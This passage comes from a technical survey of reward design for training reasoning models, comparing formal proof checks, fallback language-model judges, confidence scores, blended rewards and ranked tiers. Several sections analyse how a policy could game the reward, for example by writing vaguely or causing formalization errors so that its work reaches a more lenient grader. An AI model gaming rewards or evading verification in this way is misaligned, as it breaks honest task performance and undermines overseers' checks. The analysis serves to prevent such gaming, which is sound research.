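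| Model | Zero | Random | Plurality | ResZero | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.5 | 30.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2 | 37.0 | 34.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Rewarding the plurality answer has a precedent in *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024), which sampled 64 solutions to each problem, translated them into Isabelle and took a majority vote among those that passed verification. If none passed, it took a vote among all 64. This raised the average share of problems solved from 61.5 percent with ordinary voting to 65.0 percent, or 68.2 percent when a stronger model wrote the formal statements. The method involved no training, so a wrong majority affected only one answer. In training, rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more common in later groups, and so more likely to win the next vote.

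Both Qwen models collapsed on hard mathematics when the plurality earned the fallback reward. They solved none of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on AMC, an easier competition, fell from 22.4 percent before training to 14.8 percent, but its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, rose from 71.0 to 90.5 percent. Llama did not collapse and performed about as well as it did with a fallback reward of zero.

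Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to how GRPO treats agreement. If seven of eight attempts share the rewarded answer, each gets an advantage of only +0.38, while the eighth gets −2.65, so training eliminates minority answers even when they are correct.

By the published formulas, this arm has the same reward as plain majority voting, because supporters of the plurality earn 1 whether or not Lean verifies their answer. Yet plain majority voting, which Chen and colleagues trained separately, averaged 32.6, 30.9 and 41.4 on the three models, as much as 7 points higher than this arm. Either training runs vary a great deal, or the two arms differed in some way that isn't in the formulas.

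This matters for the choice between zero and ResZero, whose averages differ by only 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points on the three models. The unexplained gap between the two majority arms is larger than these differences on the two Qwen models. The averages have no confidence intervals, but the individual benchmarks do. The intervals overlap in 19 of the 27 comparisons (three models on nine benchmarks). ResZero is clearly higher in seven, and zero is clearly higher in one, a coding benchmark on which Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.1 percent with zero and 14.7 percent with ResZero. The overall pattern favors ResZero, but the evidence for a difference on any one model is weak.

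ResZero has a larger advantage when a model gets several tries. Chen and colleagues measured the share of problems on the five mathematics benchmarks for which at least one of 4 to 16 attempts was right. ResZero beat the zero baseline by 11.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 4.2 on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen2.5-7B, and it beat training with the answer key on all three. Some of these differences are based on few problems, since each AIME set has only 30.

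A plausible explanation is that ResZero keeps the policy from settling on one answer too early. The number of different answers per problem stayed high during training with ResZero and fell quickly under majority voting. The penalty on the plurality seems important for this, since the number dropped sharply when c was set to 0. Setting c to 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe c = 0 as equivalent to a zero fallback, but their formula still rewards popular residual answers in that case. In the example with answers A, B and C, the advantages would be 0, +1.15 and −2.31.

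Random rewards lowered average accuracy on every model, but on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama they did better than zero rewards when the model had several tries. Part of ResZero's benefit may therefore come from disrupting a premature consensus, whether or not the runner-up is a better answer.

ResZero works only when attempts have short final answers that a program can compare. With eight written proofs of the same theorem, there is no most common answer to test and no runner-up to reward. A pipeline that formalizes proofs or individual steps would need another source of reward for unchecked work, such as a language-model judge.

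Chen and colleagues trained one arm with a judge that graded every attempt in place of Lean. That arm averaged 34.0, 30.9 and 41.6 on the three models, slightly better than Lean with a zero fallback on the first two and worse on the third. None of their arms used the judge only when Lean returned no verdict.

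## Falling back on a language-model judge or on the model's confidence

A *fallback score* is used in the reward only when the formal check gives no verdict. Verified attempts still earn 1 and refuted ones 0. The fallback score usually comes from a *fallback judge*, a language model that reads and grades the written solution. Some designs instead use the confidence of the model that wrote the solution, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its own words.

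### What a fallback can add

The main argument for a fallback is that it can score attempts that fail formalization. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), which introduced PRoSFI, includes an experiment in which the policy had to write a complete Lean proof after each prose solution. The policy earned the formal reward in only 13.77 percent of cases on ProverQA-Hard, a set of difficult logic problems, and 4.35 percent on ProverQA-Extra. The few proofs that passed were typically a single automated command with little connection to the prose. The policy became less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers, and its reasoning was less sound. A fallback would have given most of the other attempts a more informative score than zero. It would also have decided most of the rewards, so the judge's quality would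 have mattered more than Lean's.

Whether a fallback improves on a default of zero depends on which attempts go unchecked. Let u be the share of correct attempts that the formal check leaves unchecked, and w the share of wrong ones. Suppose the judge passes correct unchecked attempts with probability r and wrong ones with probability e. The fallback then changes the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong work by

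$$u\,r-w\,e$$

This is positive only if r/e is greater than w/u. In the running example, formalization fails on 20 percent of correct attempts and 50 percent of wrong ones, so the judge must be more than 2.5 times as likely to pass correct work as wrong work. A judge that passes 90 percent of correct attempts and 30 percent of wrong ones narrowly meets this condition. If the formal check makes no mistakes when it reaches a verdict, this judge raises the difference from 0.80 to 0.83.

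On a topic that Mathlib covers poorly, formalization might fail on 80 percent of correct attempts and 90 percent of wrong ones. The same judge would then raise the difference in average reward between correct and wrong attempts from 0.20 to 0.65, and cut the share of correct attempts rejected from 80 to 8 percent. A fallback therefore helps most when formalization fails on nearly all attempts, and least when failure is already good evidence of error.

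The main objection is that the attempts that are hardest to check go to the weakest grader. The calculation above assumes that the judge is equally accurate on checked and unchecked work, but unchecked work tends to be harder, longer or vaguer. The policy can also increase the amount of unchecked work by writing vaguely.

### How well judges grade written proofs

A judge's prompt can change its verdicts as much as its ability does. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, gave one 30-billion-parameter model three prompts and took the majority of five judgments. They tested the model on 204 human-graded competition proofs and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers.

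The second set contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the published precision and recall are enough to calculate how many wrong answers the judge accepted. The last column of the table gives that figure.

| Prompt | Precision on proofs | Recall on proofs | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 18% | 99.9% | 75% | 54% |
| Proof-specific | 23% | 99.96% | 67% | 44% |
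| Strict proof-specific | 58% | 87% | 16% | 8% |

With the general-purpose prompt, the judge accepted almost every correct proof, but more than four fifths of the proofs it accepted were wrong. The strict prompt tripled the share of accepted proofs that were correct. On the numerical problems, though, the judge with the strict prompt rejected most solutions, whether their final answers were right or wrong, and the difference between the acceptance rates for the two groups fell from 21 to 7 percentage points. Some rejections of solutions with right answers may have been justified, since a flawed argument can reach a right answer.

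Mahdavi and colleagues then trained the judge with reinforcement learning on human-graded proofs. Training removed most of the difference between prompts and raised precision on proofs from 23 to 54 percent with the ordinary proof-specific prompt. On the numerical problems, precision rose only from 60 to 63 percent, while recall fell from 67 to 17 percent. The researchers suspect the judge had learned to detect missing justifications and to be more cautious, without getting better at checking the mathematics.

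GPT-5 also graded 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Showing it a correct solution or taking a majority of five judgments did not fix this. This error rate matters most when correct work is rare. If 5 percent of attempts are correct and the judge passes all of them along with 7 in 48 of the wrong ones, only about a quarter of the attempts it passes are correct.

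Specialized training has since produced better judges. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on about 20,900 examples. Several language models had agreed on the labels, and people had audited samples of them. The 32-billion-parameter judge classified 82.4 percent of 238 test proofs correctly, up from 72.5 percent before training. A judge that accepted every proof would have scored 59 percent.

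Early in training, Yang and colleagues' judges tended to accept proofs after a short, superficial review, because finding an error takes a longer analysis. Standard GRPO weighting amplified these short acceptances when they happened to be right. The team therefore changed how much weight the update gives to responses of different lengths. Without such a correction, training a judge can make it more permissive, which is particularly harmful when the judge is used as a fallback.

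Human graders still agree with one another more than models agree with them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to olympiad problems and had two people grade 48 of the altered solutions from 0 to 7. The graders' agreement was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades that closely.

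Judging proofs in research mathematics is harder still. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), experts classified submitted proofs about mathematical constants as correct, partial or seriously flawed. Verdicts from Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna matched the experts' 66.2 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common verdict would have matched 39.4 percent of the time. The models were too lenient in 20.0 percent of cases and too strict in 13.9 percent.

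Sorani and colleagues then gave the judges summaries of each submission, with lists of possible problems in the proof and its supporting code. False acceptances fell from 7.1 to 4.9 percent of all verdicts, but the judges were too strict in 18.0 percent of cases, and their agreement with the experts fell to 63.3 percent. The experts had also consulted AI-written summaries while grading, so fully independent experts might agree with the judges less often.

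### How strict a fallback judge should be

A stricter judge accepts less wrong work but also less correct work. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured this trade-off on 300 proofs of olympiad-level problems. They used a general model and two specialized versions of it as judges, and varied how many judgments had to give a proof full marks before it was accepted. A jury of three models from other companies supplied the reference grades.

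The last two columns of the table apply the earlier formula to their results. They show how much each rule, used as a fallback, would change the difference between acceptance rates, compared with a default of zero.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Change if 20% of correct and 50% of wrong work is unchecked | Change if 80% and 90% is unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
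| General model, all 8 judgments | 77% | 32% | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| Two specialists, 12 of 16 | 69% | 25% | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| Two specialists, 14 of 16 | 41% | 17% | 0.00 | +0.17 |
| One specialist, all 8 | 31% | 4.5% | +0.04 | +0.21 |
| Two specialists, all 16 | 19% | 1.1% | +0.03 | +0.14 |

The best level of strictness for a judge depends on how often formalization fails and on which solutions. If it fails mostly on incorrect solutions, none of these judges improves much on assigning zero reward by default, and the lenient ones don't improve on it at all. If it fails on almost everything, the lenient judges help the most because they reward more of the correct solutions.

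These figures are only a rough guide because the test set favored difficult proofs with high scores, and the calculation ignores any change in how the policy writes. Moshkov and colleagues chose the strictest two-specialist rule for a search system, in which a false acceptance ends the search and a false rejection only delays it. A false rejection can do more damage in training, where it can push the policy away from correct work.

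More judgments do not help when the judges all make the same mistake. In the same experiment, all 24 judgments from the three models gave full marks to a proof whose claimed optimum has an explicit counterexample. The system later scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its own judges and the separate jury had both estimated about 32, because they gave too much credit to two proofs that the official graders awarded one point each. A proof assistant can check a counterexample, so trying to refute an attempt before sending it to a judge could catch some of these errors.

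### What changes when the judge supplies only some rewards

Judges can provide useful training rewards when they grade every attempt. Moshkov and colleagues trained one of their specialist models with rewards from a proof judge. When each model wrote, checked and revised its own proofs, the specialist scored 180 of 210 points on 30 problems, compared with 162 for the general model it started from.

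*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs, with rewards from a 20-billion-parameter judge that had a detailed marking scheme for each problem. After supervised training on example proofs, this reinforcement learning raised the model's score on ProofBench from 33.3 to 44.9 percent, but its score on IMO-ProofBench stayed at about 40 percent. A human evaluator reviewed a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. The evaluator compared these proofs with grades from Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the benchmarks, so the review is weaker evidence about errors specific to the smaller judge used in training.

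A language-model judge can reward superficial features. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a policy's score from a small judge rose sharply even though its true accuracy had peaked early.

The way Qu and colleagues chose their judge points to a problem specific to fallbacks. They subtracted each problem's average score from its grades and compared the results with those of a reference grader. This measure does not penalize a judge for adding one point to every solution, because group-relative training ignores a constant offset. A strict prompt gave an average error of 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and the alternatives gave between 1.36 and 1.57.

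A judge that works well as the only reward can work badly as a fallback, because it then grades only part of the group and its leniency no longer cancels out. Suppose that all eight attempts at a problem are wrong. Lean refutes five, and the judge grades the three unchecked attempts, giving each the 0.2 it gives any wrong solution. The unchecked attempts then have an advantage of +1.29 and the refuted ones −0.77. If the judge had graded all eight, each would have received 0.2 and every advantage would have been zero.

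### Routing by attempt and routing by problem

This problem comes from *routing by attempt*, in which the outcome of an attempt's formal check determines which grader scores it. The policy's writing affects that outcome, so training can favor writing that sends attempts to the more generous grader.

Under *routing by problem*, the designer chooses the grader before the policy writes anything. For example, a number theory problem might always go to Lean, where unchecked attempts score zero, while a geometry problem always goes to the judge. The same grader then scores all eight attempts at a problem. A vague solution to the number theory problem is therefore never sent to the judge, and any constant leniency on the geometry problem cancels when its attempts are compared with each other.

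A pipeline can also route by the type of claim, sending an equation to a solver and a commonsense statement to a judge. This is as secure as routing by problem only if the policy cannot change the type. If a classifier assigns the type from the policy's sentences, the policy could learn to phrase a doubtful equation as a loose verbal claim so that it goes to the judge.

*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) checks and improves a model's answers at answer time and does no training. It splits each answer into small claims and sorts them into six types. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. Commonsense, vague and probabilistic claims go to a panel of language models, whose votes are weighted by their stated confidence.

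For each claim that goes to the solver, the system writes three candidate formulas and requires most of them to be logically equivalent. If the solver finds a contradiction, it identifies a small set of conditions whose removal would restore consistency, and the model uses that set to revise its answer.

Singh and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system with GPT-OSS-120B, one that sent every claim to the solver and one that sent every claim to the panel.

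| Benchmark | Both graders | Solver for every claim | Panel for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, logic in natural language | 84.7 | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| ProofWriter, synthetic logic | 89.9 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| ZebraLogic, logic-grid puzzles | 91.0 | 90.9 | 70.2 |
| AR-LSAT, law-school entrance puzzles | 91.7 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BBEH, mixed reasoning | 58.9 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 30.5 | 15.2 | 13.2 |

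Using both graders gave the best result on all six benchmarks. On the logic-grid puzzles, the solver accounted for nearly all of the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are harder to translate into logic, routing doubled the score. These results support the coverage argument, at least when nothing trains the model to exploit the difference between graders.

VERGE first routes claims by type, but if an attempt to check a claim with the solver ends in a syntax error, a missing definition or a timeout, the system sends the claim to the panel. This could happen often with a weaker formalizer. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote valid solver code only about 30 percent of the time, while the larger models exceeded 90 percent. The classifier was right on 94 percent of 54 test claims. It sent one of the 32 claims meant for the panel to the solver, so about two claims meant for the solver went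 to the panel, which is the kind of error that would matter in training.

The scores would also create a bad incentive if they were used as training rewards. A claim earns 1.0 if the solver proves it, 0.9 if the panel supports it, 0.7 if the solver finds it consistent with the context but unproved, and 0 if it contradicts the context. If the panel supported the claim, a syntax error would therefore raise the score of a consistent but unproved claim by 0.2 and that of a contradictory claim by 0.9. A check on the whole answer can catch some contradictions between claims graded by the solver and claims graded by the panel, but it depends on further translations by a language model.

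### Confidence as the fallback in LogicReward

*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei et al., 2025; published at ICLR 2026) uses the model's confidence as a fallback when building training data. It takes about 6,000 questions from eight datasets on logic and everyday inference. Qwen3-8B wrote five responses to each question and GPT-4o wrote three. Each step in a response names its premises, adds any unstated assumption it needs and draws a conclusion. A language model then translates the step for the proof assistant Isabelle.

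The logic score of a step is

$$L=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it parses and Isabelle accepts the inference}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if it parses and Isabelle does not accept it}\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t & \text{if it does not parse}\end{cases}$$

where n is the number of tokens in the written inference and pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t. The fallback is thus the mean token probability, which lies between 0 and 1.

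Suppose a puzzle states that every surgeon at a clinic is a doctor and that Dana is a doctor there. A response concludes that Dana is a surgeon. This does not follow, so the step scores 0 if its translation parses. If the response words the same inference in a way that causes a syntax error, the step's score is instead its mean token probability. That could plausibly be 0.9 even though the step is wrong, because most words in a fluent sentence are easy to predict.

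Other terms in the reward make the difference smaller. The system averages the logic score with a premise score, which measures how closely the premises match the text of the question. It then averages over all steps and weights the result equally with the correctness of the final answer. The table shows each stage of this calculation for the wrong step, assuming a correct final answer, four other steps with perfect scores, and a premise score of 1 for every step.

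| Quantity | Wrong step parses | Wrong step does not parse |
|---|---|---|
| Logic score of the step | 0 | 0.9 |
| Step score with the premise term | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Average over five steps | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Final score with the answer term | 0.95 | 0.995 |

The unparseable version still scores higher, by 0.045. Even a small difference can change which responses are used for training, because Xu, Fei and colleagues select them by rank. They use the highest-scoring response to each question for supervised training, then pair it with the lowest-scoring one for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

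The score can also favor wording a correct step so that it fails to parse. A step that parses earns 1 if Isabelle accepts it and 0 otherwise, so with a fallback of 0.9, parsing raises the expected score only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 90 percent. This is the problem described in the payoff model, where failed translation earns a positive reward and failed proof search earns zero. Xu, Fei and colleagues report that responses generally had low logic scores before data refinement. In 300 examples they inspected, Isabelle had rejected some apparently valid steps because an assumption was missing.

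Offline selection limits how far the problem can spread, because fixed models write the eight responses and the system never scores the trained model's own responses for another round of selection. Suppose, as a worst case, that 10 percent of responses contain a certain unparseable phrase and that a response with the phrase always ranks first. At least one of eight independent responses contains the phrase 57 percent of the time, so 57 percent of the selected responses would contain it. This large increase happens only once under offline selection. If the trained model reproduced this share and then wrote the next eight responses, the phrase would appear in more than 99 percent of the next selection.

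Online training repeats this feedback continually. GRPO would also undo the dilution, because when a group has only two reward values, a gap of 0.045 produces the same advantages as a gap of 0.9. If the confidence score comes from the policy itself, each update that reinforces a phrase also raises the probability of its tokens, which raises the fallback score for using the phrase again. Xu, Fei and colleagues leave online reinforcement learning to future work because the formal checks are slow.

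They compared their reward with three others by training Llama-3.1-8B on data that each reward selected from the same source. One alternative ranked responses by confidence alone, one by a process reward model (trained to score individual steps), and one by GPT-4o's judgment. All three also used the correct answers.

| Reward used to select the data | Reported average | Equal-weight average of the eight published scores |
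|---|---|---|
| LogicReward | 71.4 | 68.9 |
| Process reward model | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| Confidence | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| Language-model judge | 60.2 | 62.4 |

The reported averages do not match the scores for the individual datasets. Weighting the datasets equally keeps the ranking the same but reduces LogicReward's lead over the process reward model from 5.4 points to about 1.5. LogicReward has the highest score on three of the eight datasets. By the reported averages, training on data selected by the judge did not improve the model, which scored 60.4 before training.

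Without the correct answers, LogicReward's lead shrank to 1 point over confidence, 2 over the process reward model and 4.7 over the judge. This comparison is more relevant to a pipeline without an answer key, and it suggests that much of the benefit in the main experiment came from the answer term.

Removing the logic score lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, which is good evidence that the score as a whole was useful. But the score combines Isabelle's verdicts with the confidence fallback, and no ablation separates them, so the result doesn't show whether the fallback helped. A direct test would replace only the fallback with zero, or leave the unparseable steps out of the average. The weak result for confidence alone doesn't rule out a benefit, since confidence could be a poor reward for every step and still be better than zero for the steps that Isabelle cannot parse.

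### Limiting the incentive to reach the fallback

The simplest remedy is to multiply the fallback score by a discount factor, chosen with the payoff model's formula so that avoiding the check no longer increases expected reward. In GRPO, though, the discount cancels out in any group without verified attempts if the judge gives only pass or fail.

Capping the fallback below the score for verified work has the same limitation. Because a proof earns more than a judge's approval, the cap rewards a policy for producing checkable, correct work when it can do so reliably. But when a policy's solution is likely to be wrong, the alternative to the capped score is zero, so VERGE's cap of 0.9 would do little to discourage the policy from avoiding verification.

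A stricter judge addresses these groups more directly because it rewards fewer wrong attempts. If a group contains six refuted attempts and two wrong unchecked ones, the most lenient rule that Moshkov and colleagues tested would pass at least one of the two about 53 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for the strictest rule, assuming independent errors. But the strictest rule would also reject 81 percent of correct proofs, so the fallback would lose most of the coverage that justified it.

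*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of systems that improve their own instructions, proposes that a mechanical rejection should override a judge's approval, and never the reverse. A fallback already follows this rule for refuted attempts. Extending the rule to syntax errors would remove the incentive to cause them but would also bring back the default of zero reward. Even for refuted attempts, the rule can give the wrong result if the translation is inaccurate.

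Routing by problem removes the incentive without requiring a particular discount or level of strictness. Before training, a designer could run the autoformalizer on solutions from a fixed model, then send a problem to the formal check only if enough of its solutions receive a verdict. The main drawback is that correct solutions to problems sent to the formal check can still fail to formalize and earn zero.

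The policy can still learn to exploit the judge's errors on the problems assigned to the judge, and these are likely to be the problems where the judge is least accurate. The designer can reduce the influence of these problems by multiplying the advantages of their attempts by a factor below 1. GRPO can cancel a discount on the reward when it divides by the standard deviation, but it does not cancel this factor, which is applied after the division. None of the experiments described here compares routing by problem with routing by attempt during online training.

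## Blending formal and informal signals in one reward

A fallback judge grades an attempt only when the formal check gives no verdict. A *blended reward* uses an informal score on every attempt, including those that the proof assistant has verified or refuted. The simplest version is a weighted average:

$$R = wV + (1-w)J$$

The formal verdict V is 1 for a verified attempt and 0 for a refuted one. J is an informal score between 0 and 1 that can come from a language-model judge, a comparison with an answer key, or a reward model (a network trained to give better answers higher scores). The weight w sets how much the formal verdict counts.

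Blending makes the most sense when the two signals measure different things. A formal check of the final answer doesn't assess the argument, but a judge can. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes a system that combines a solver's verdict on each reasoning step with a judge's view of whether the step's explanation is grounded in the problem. The system uses the combined score to search for a good solution, not for training. The premise score in LogicReward has a similar purpose.

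### When the verdict is missing

An unchecked attempt has no V. The designer can either treat V as 0, which makes the reward (1 − w)J, or drop the formal term and rescale the remaining weight to 1, which makes the reward J. The table shows both choices for w = 0.5 and a judge that gives correct work 0.9 and wrong work 0.3.

| Attempt | Missing V counts as 0 | Formal term dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and verified | 0.95 | 0.95 |
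| Correct but unchecked | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Wrong and unchecked | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Wrong and refuted | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When a missing V counts as 0, an unchecked attempt earns the same as a refuted one with the same informal score, and w less than a verified one, so the model gains nothing directly when its attempt goes unchecked. If the designer drops the V term instead, a wrong attempt earns twice as much if it goes unchecked.

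Dropping the term turns the blend back into a fallback. Let p_v be the probability that the pipeline would verify a solution and p_r the probability that it would refute it. Avoiding the check gains wJ in the second case and loses w(1 − J) in the first, so the average gain is

$$w\,[\,J\,p_r-(1-J)\,p_v\,]$$

This is the payoff model's formula with the judge's score in place of the default reward, multiplied by w. The weight changes the size of the incentive but not its direction. In a group of refuted attempts and unchecked wrong attempts with equal informal scores, GRPO removes the weight's effect on size, as it does with a fixed default reward. If a missing V counts as 0, all the rewards in such a group are equal and the group has no effect.

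Counting a missing V as 0 also removes a weakness of fallback judges. Since the judge grades every attempt with the same weight, a constant leniency cancels when GRPO compares the attempts. But vague writing can still pay if the judge likes it. Suppose that vagueness raises the judge's score by Δ and prevents a verdict. It then increases the expected reward whenever

$$\Delta>\frac{w}{1-w}\,p_v$$

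With w = 0.5, a solution that the pipeline would verify 80 percent of the time would need a gain of more than 0.8 from the judge, compared with more than 0.1 for a solution that it would verify 10 percent of the time.

Counting a missing V as 0 lowers the reward for correct work that fails to formalize. The next table uses the earlier group of four verified, two correct but unchecked, and two refuted attempts, with the same judge and weight as above.

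| Attempts | Perfect check | Default of 0, no judge | Blend, missing V counts as 0 | Blend, formal term dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct and verified | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.95 | +0.63 |
| Two correct but unchecked | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.51 | +0.48 |
| Two wrong and refuted | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.39 | −1.73 |

The blend halves the false penalty on the two unchecked attempts. Dropping the formal term removes the penalty and gives rewards close to those from a perfect check, but it also rewards wrong attempts for avoiding the check. Dropping the term is more attractive when the judge is good and more dangerous when the policy can influence whether its work formalizes.

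Dropping a term from the reward is safe if the policy cannot control when the term is dropped. In VeriLogic, for example, only the arguments for "true" and "false" come with a Lean proof, so Chen and colleagues leave the proof term out of the score for the "unknown" argument. They compare each argument only with the same kind of argument in other responses to the problem, so the missing term gives the "unknown" argument no advantage over the other two. The policy also cannot avoid the score for a failed proof by replacing a "true" or "false" argument with an "unknown" one, because every response must contain all three.

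### Ranked tiers

A weighted average lets a high informal score make up for a failed or missing formal verdict. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, the formal verdict V has weight w, and a missing V counts as 0, then a verified attempt earns at least w and an unverified one earns at most 1 − w. When w is below 0.5, a fluent but unverified attempt can outrank a verified one.

*Ranked tiers* rule this out directly. Every verified attempt outranks every unverified one, and informal scores only order the attempts within a tier. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use this design in a method called HERO (for "hybrid ensemble reward optimization"). For each problem, they rescale the informal scores within each tier so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If sᵢ is the rescaled score of attempt *i*, the reward is

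$$r_i=\begin{cases}1-\beta+2\beta s_i & \text{if the check accepts the attempt}\\ -\alpha+2\alpha s_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

With α and β both set to 0.05, accepted attempts earn between 0.95 and 1.05, and the rest earn between −0.05 and 0.05. The two ranges don't overlap as long as α and β add up to less than 1.

The width of the lower tier limits how much reward an attempt can gain by avoiding the check. Suppose that unchecked and refuted attempts share this tier and that α = β. An attempt that avoids the check gains at most 2α, by moving from the bottom of the lower tier to the top, and loses at least 1 − 2α if the pipeline would have verified it. If the pipeline would verify it with probability p_v, the expected gain is at most 2α − p_v. With α = 0.05, avoiding the check cannot raise the expected reward of a solution whose probability of being verified is above 10 percent.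 Putting unchecked attempts in their own tier above refuted ones removes this protection, because an attempt that would be refuted then gets a higher reward by going unchecked, whatever its informal score.

Narrow tiers barely help correct attempts that fail to formalize. Suppose the informal scores in the group above put the two correct but unchecked attempts at the top of the lower tier and the two refuted attempts at the bottom, and spread the verified attempts evenly over the upper tier. The unchecked attempts then get an advantage of −0.90, only slightly better than the −1.00 they get from a default reward of zero.

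The tiers matter much more in groups without a verified attempt, where every advantage would otherwise be zero. The informal scores alone determine the advantages in these groups, and α cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The cap on the reward therefore does not limit the informal score's effect on training. The same is true of a weighted blend, since wV is 0 for every attempt in such a group. Rescaling makes small differences count even more. If the reward model's scores for a group of failed attempts range only from 2.00 to 2.01, the lowest still receives −α and the highest +α.

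### How HERO performed

Tao and colleagues tested ranked tiers without autoformalization. Their check is a rule-based program that compares the final answer with a reference answer, and their informal score comes from a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics. The program rejects many correct answers written in unusual formats, so the lower tier contains correct work, as it would in a formalization pipeline.

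They first compared the two signals on 750 responses to 250 problems with hard-to-check answers. One version of the rule-based program accepted 68 percent of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. At its most lenient threshold, the reward model accepted 92 percent of the correct responses but also 46 percent of the wrong ones.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 2,000 problems with each reward. The training problems had answers the program could check, answers it had failed to confirm, or an equal mix of the two. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two with hard-to-check answers.

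| Training problems | Benchmarks | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in all six comparisons, and again in all six with a second, weaker 8-billion-parameter model. The scores for the reward model alone on the four easy benchmarks are identical for two different training sets, which may be a copying error. The hard-to-check training problems resemble a topic on which formalization usually fails. Training on them with the rule alone left the model slightly below the 48.2 it averaged on the easy benchmarks before reinforcement learning. HERO avoided this drop, but its lead over the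 reward model alone shrank to 1.7 points on the easy benchmarks and 2.8 on the hard ones, presumably because the rule accepted too few attempts to help much.

The experiment also compared tiers with plain weighted sums, using the easy-to-check training problems. The best of three sums, which gave the rule weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, scored 58.7 on the easy benchmarks and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard ones. The rule alone scored 58.3 and 61.0, so adding the reward model this way gained almost nothing. HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2.

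This is good evidence for tiers over the sums that Tao and colleagues tried, but weaker evidence against weighted blends in general. The reward model's scores have no fixed upper limit, and their average exceeded 30 in one training run. If the researchers added these raw scores to a verdict worth at most 1, even a weight of 0.9 on the verdict could not have kept accepted attempts ranked above rejected ones. A blend with a bounded J and w above 0.5 ranks attempts much like HERO does.

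HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a factor between 0.4 and 3.0, which is larger when the reward model's scores for that problem vary more. Removing this factor lowered the two results from 62.0 to 60.8 and from 73.2 to 69.4, so the tiers account for most of the lead over the weighted sums. This effect is puzzling, because a multiplier shared by the whole group cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The researchers may have applied the factor to the advantages instead, or the difference may be variation between runs.

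Informal scores helped most in the lower tier. Giving graded rewards only to rejected attempts raised accuracy from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easy-to-check benchmarks and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the hard-to-check ones. Narrow tiers worked best on easy-to-check problems, while mixed training did better with α set to 0.1 or 0.2. A reward model with 72 billion parameters performed about as well as the one with 7 billion.

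The lower tier works only if the informal score ranks failed attempts sensibly. Tao and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored an accepted attempt above a rejected attempt at the same problem. In the median group it did so 92 percent of the time, but in about 14 percent of groups its ranking was close to random. They could measure this only in groups that contained both kinds of attempt, so the informal score's accuracy is unknown in groups where the rule accepts nothing, which is where the score has the most influence.

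HERO's upper tier also works only if its check rarely accepts wrong answers. In a pipeline like JURY-RL's, where about 15 percent of the certified answers are wrong, the wrong answers would enter the upper tier, and no informal score could move them below a correct but unchecked attempt. A weighted blend with a smaller w would let a judge's low score count against an unfaithful formalization, but it would also let the judge overrule some valid proofs.

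### PRoSFI: an answer key blended with checked steps

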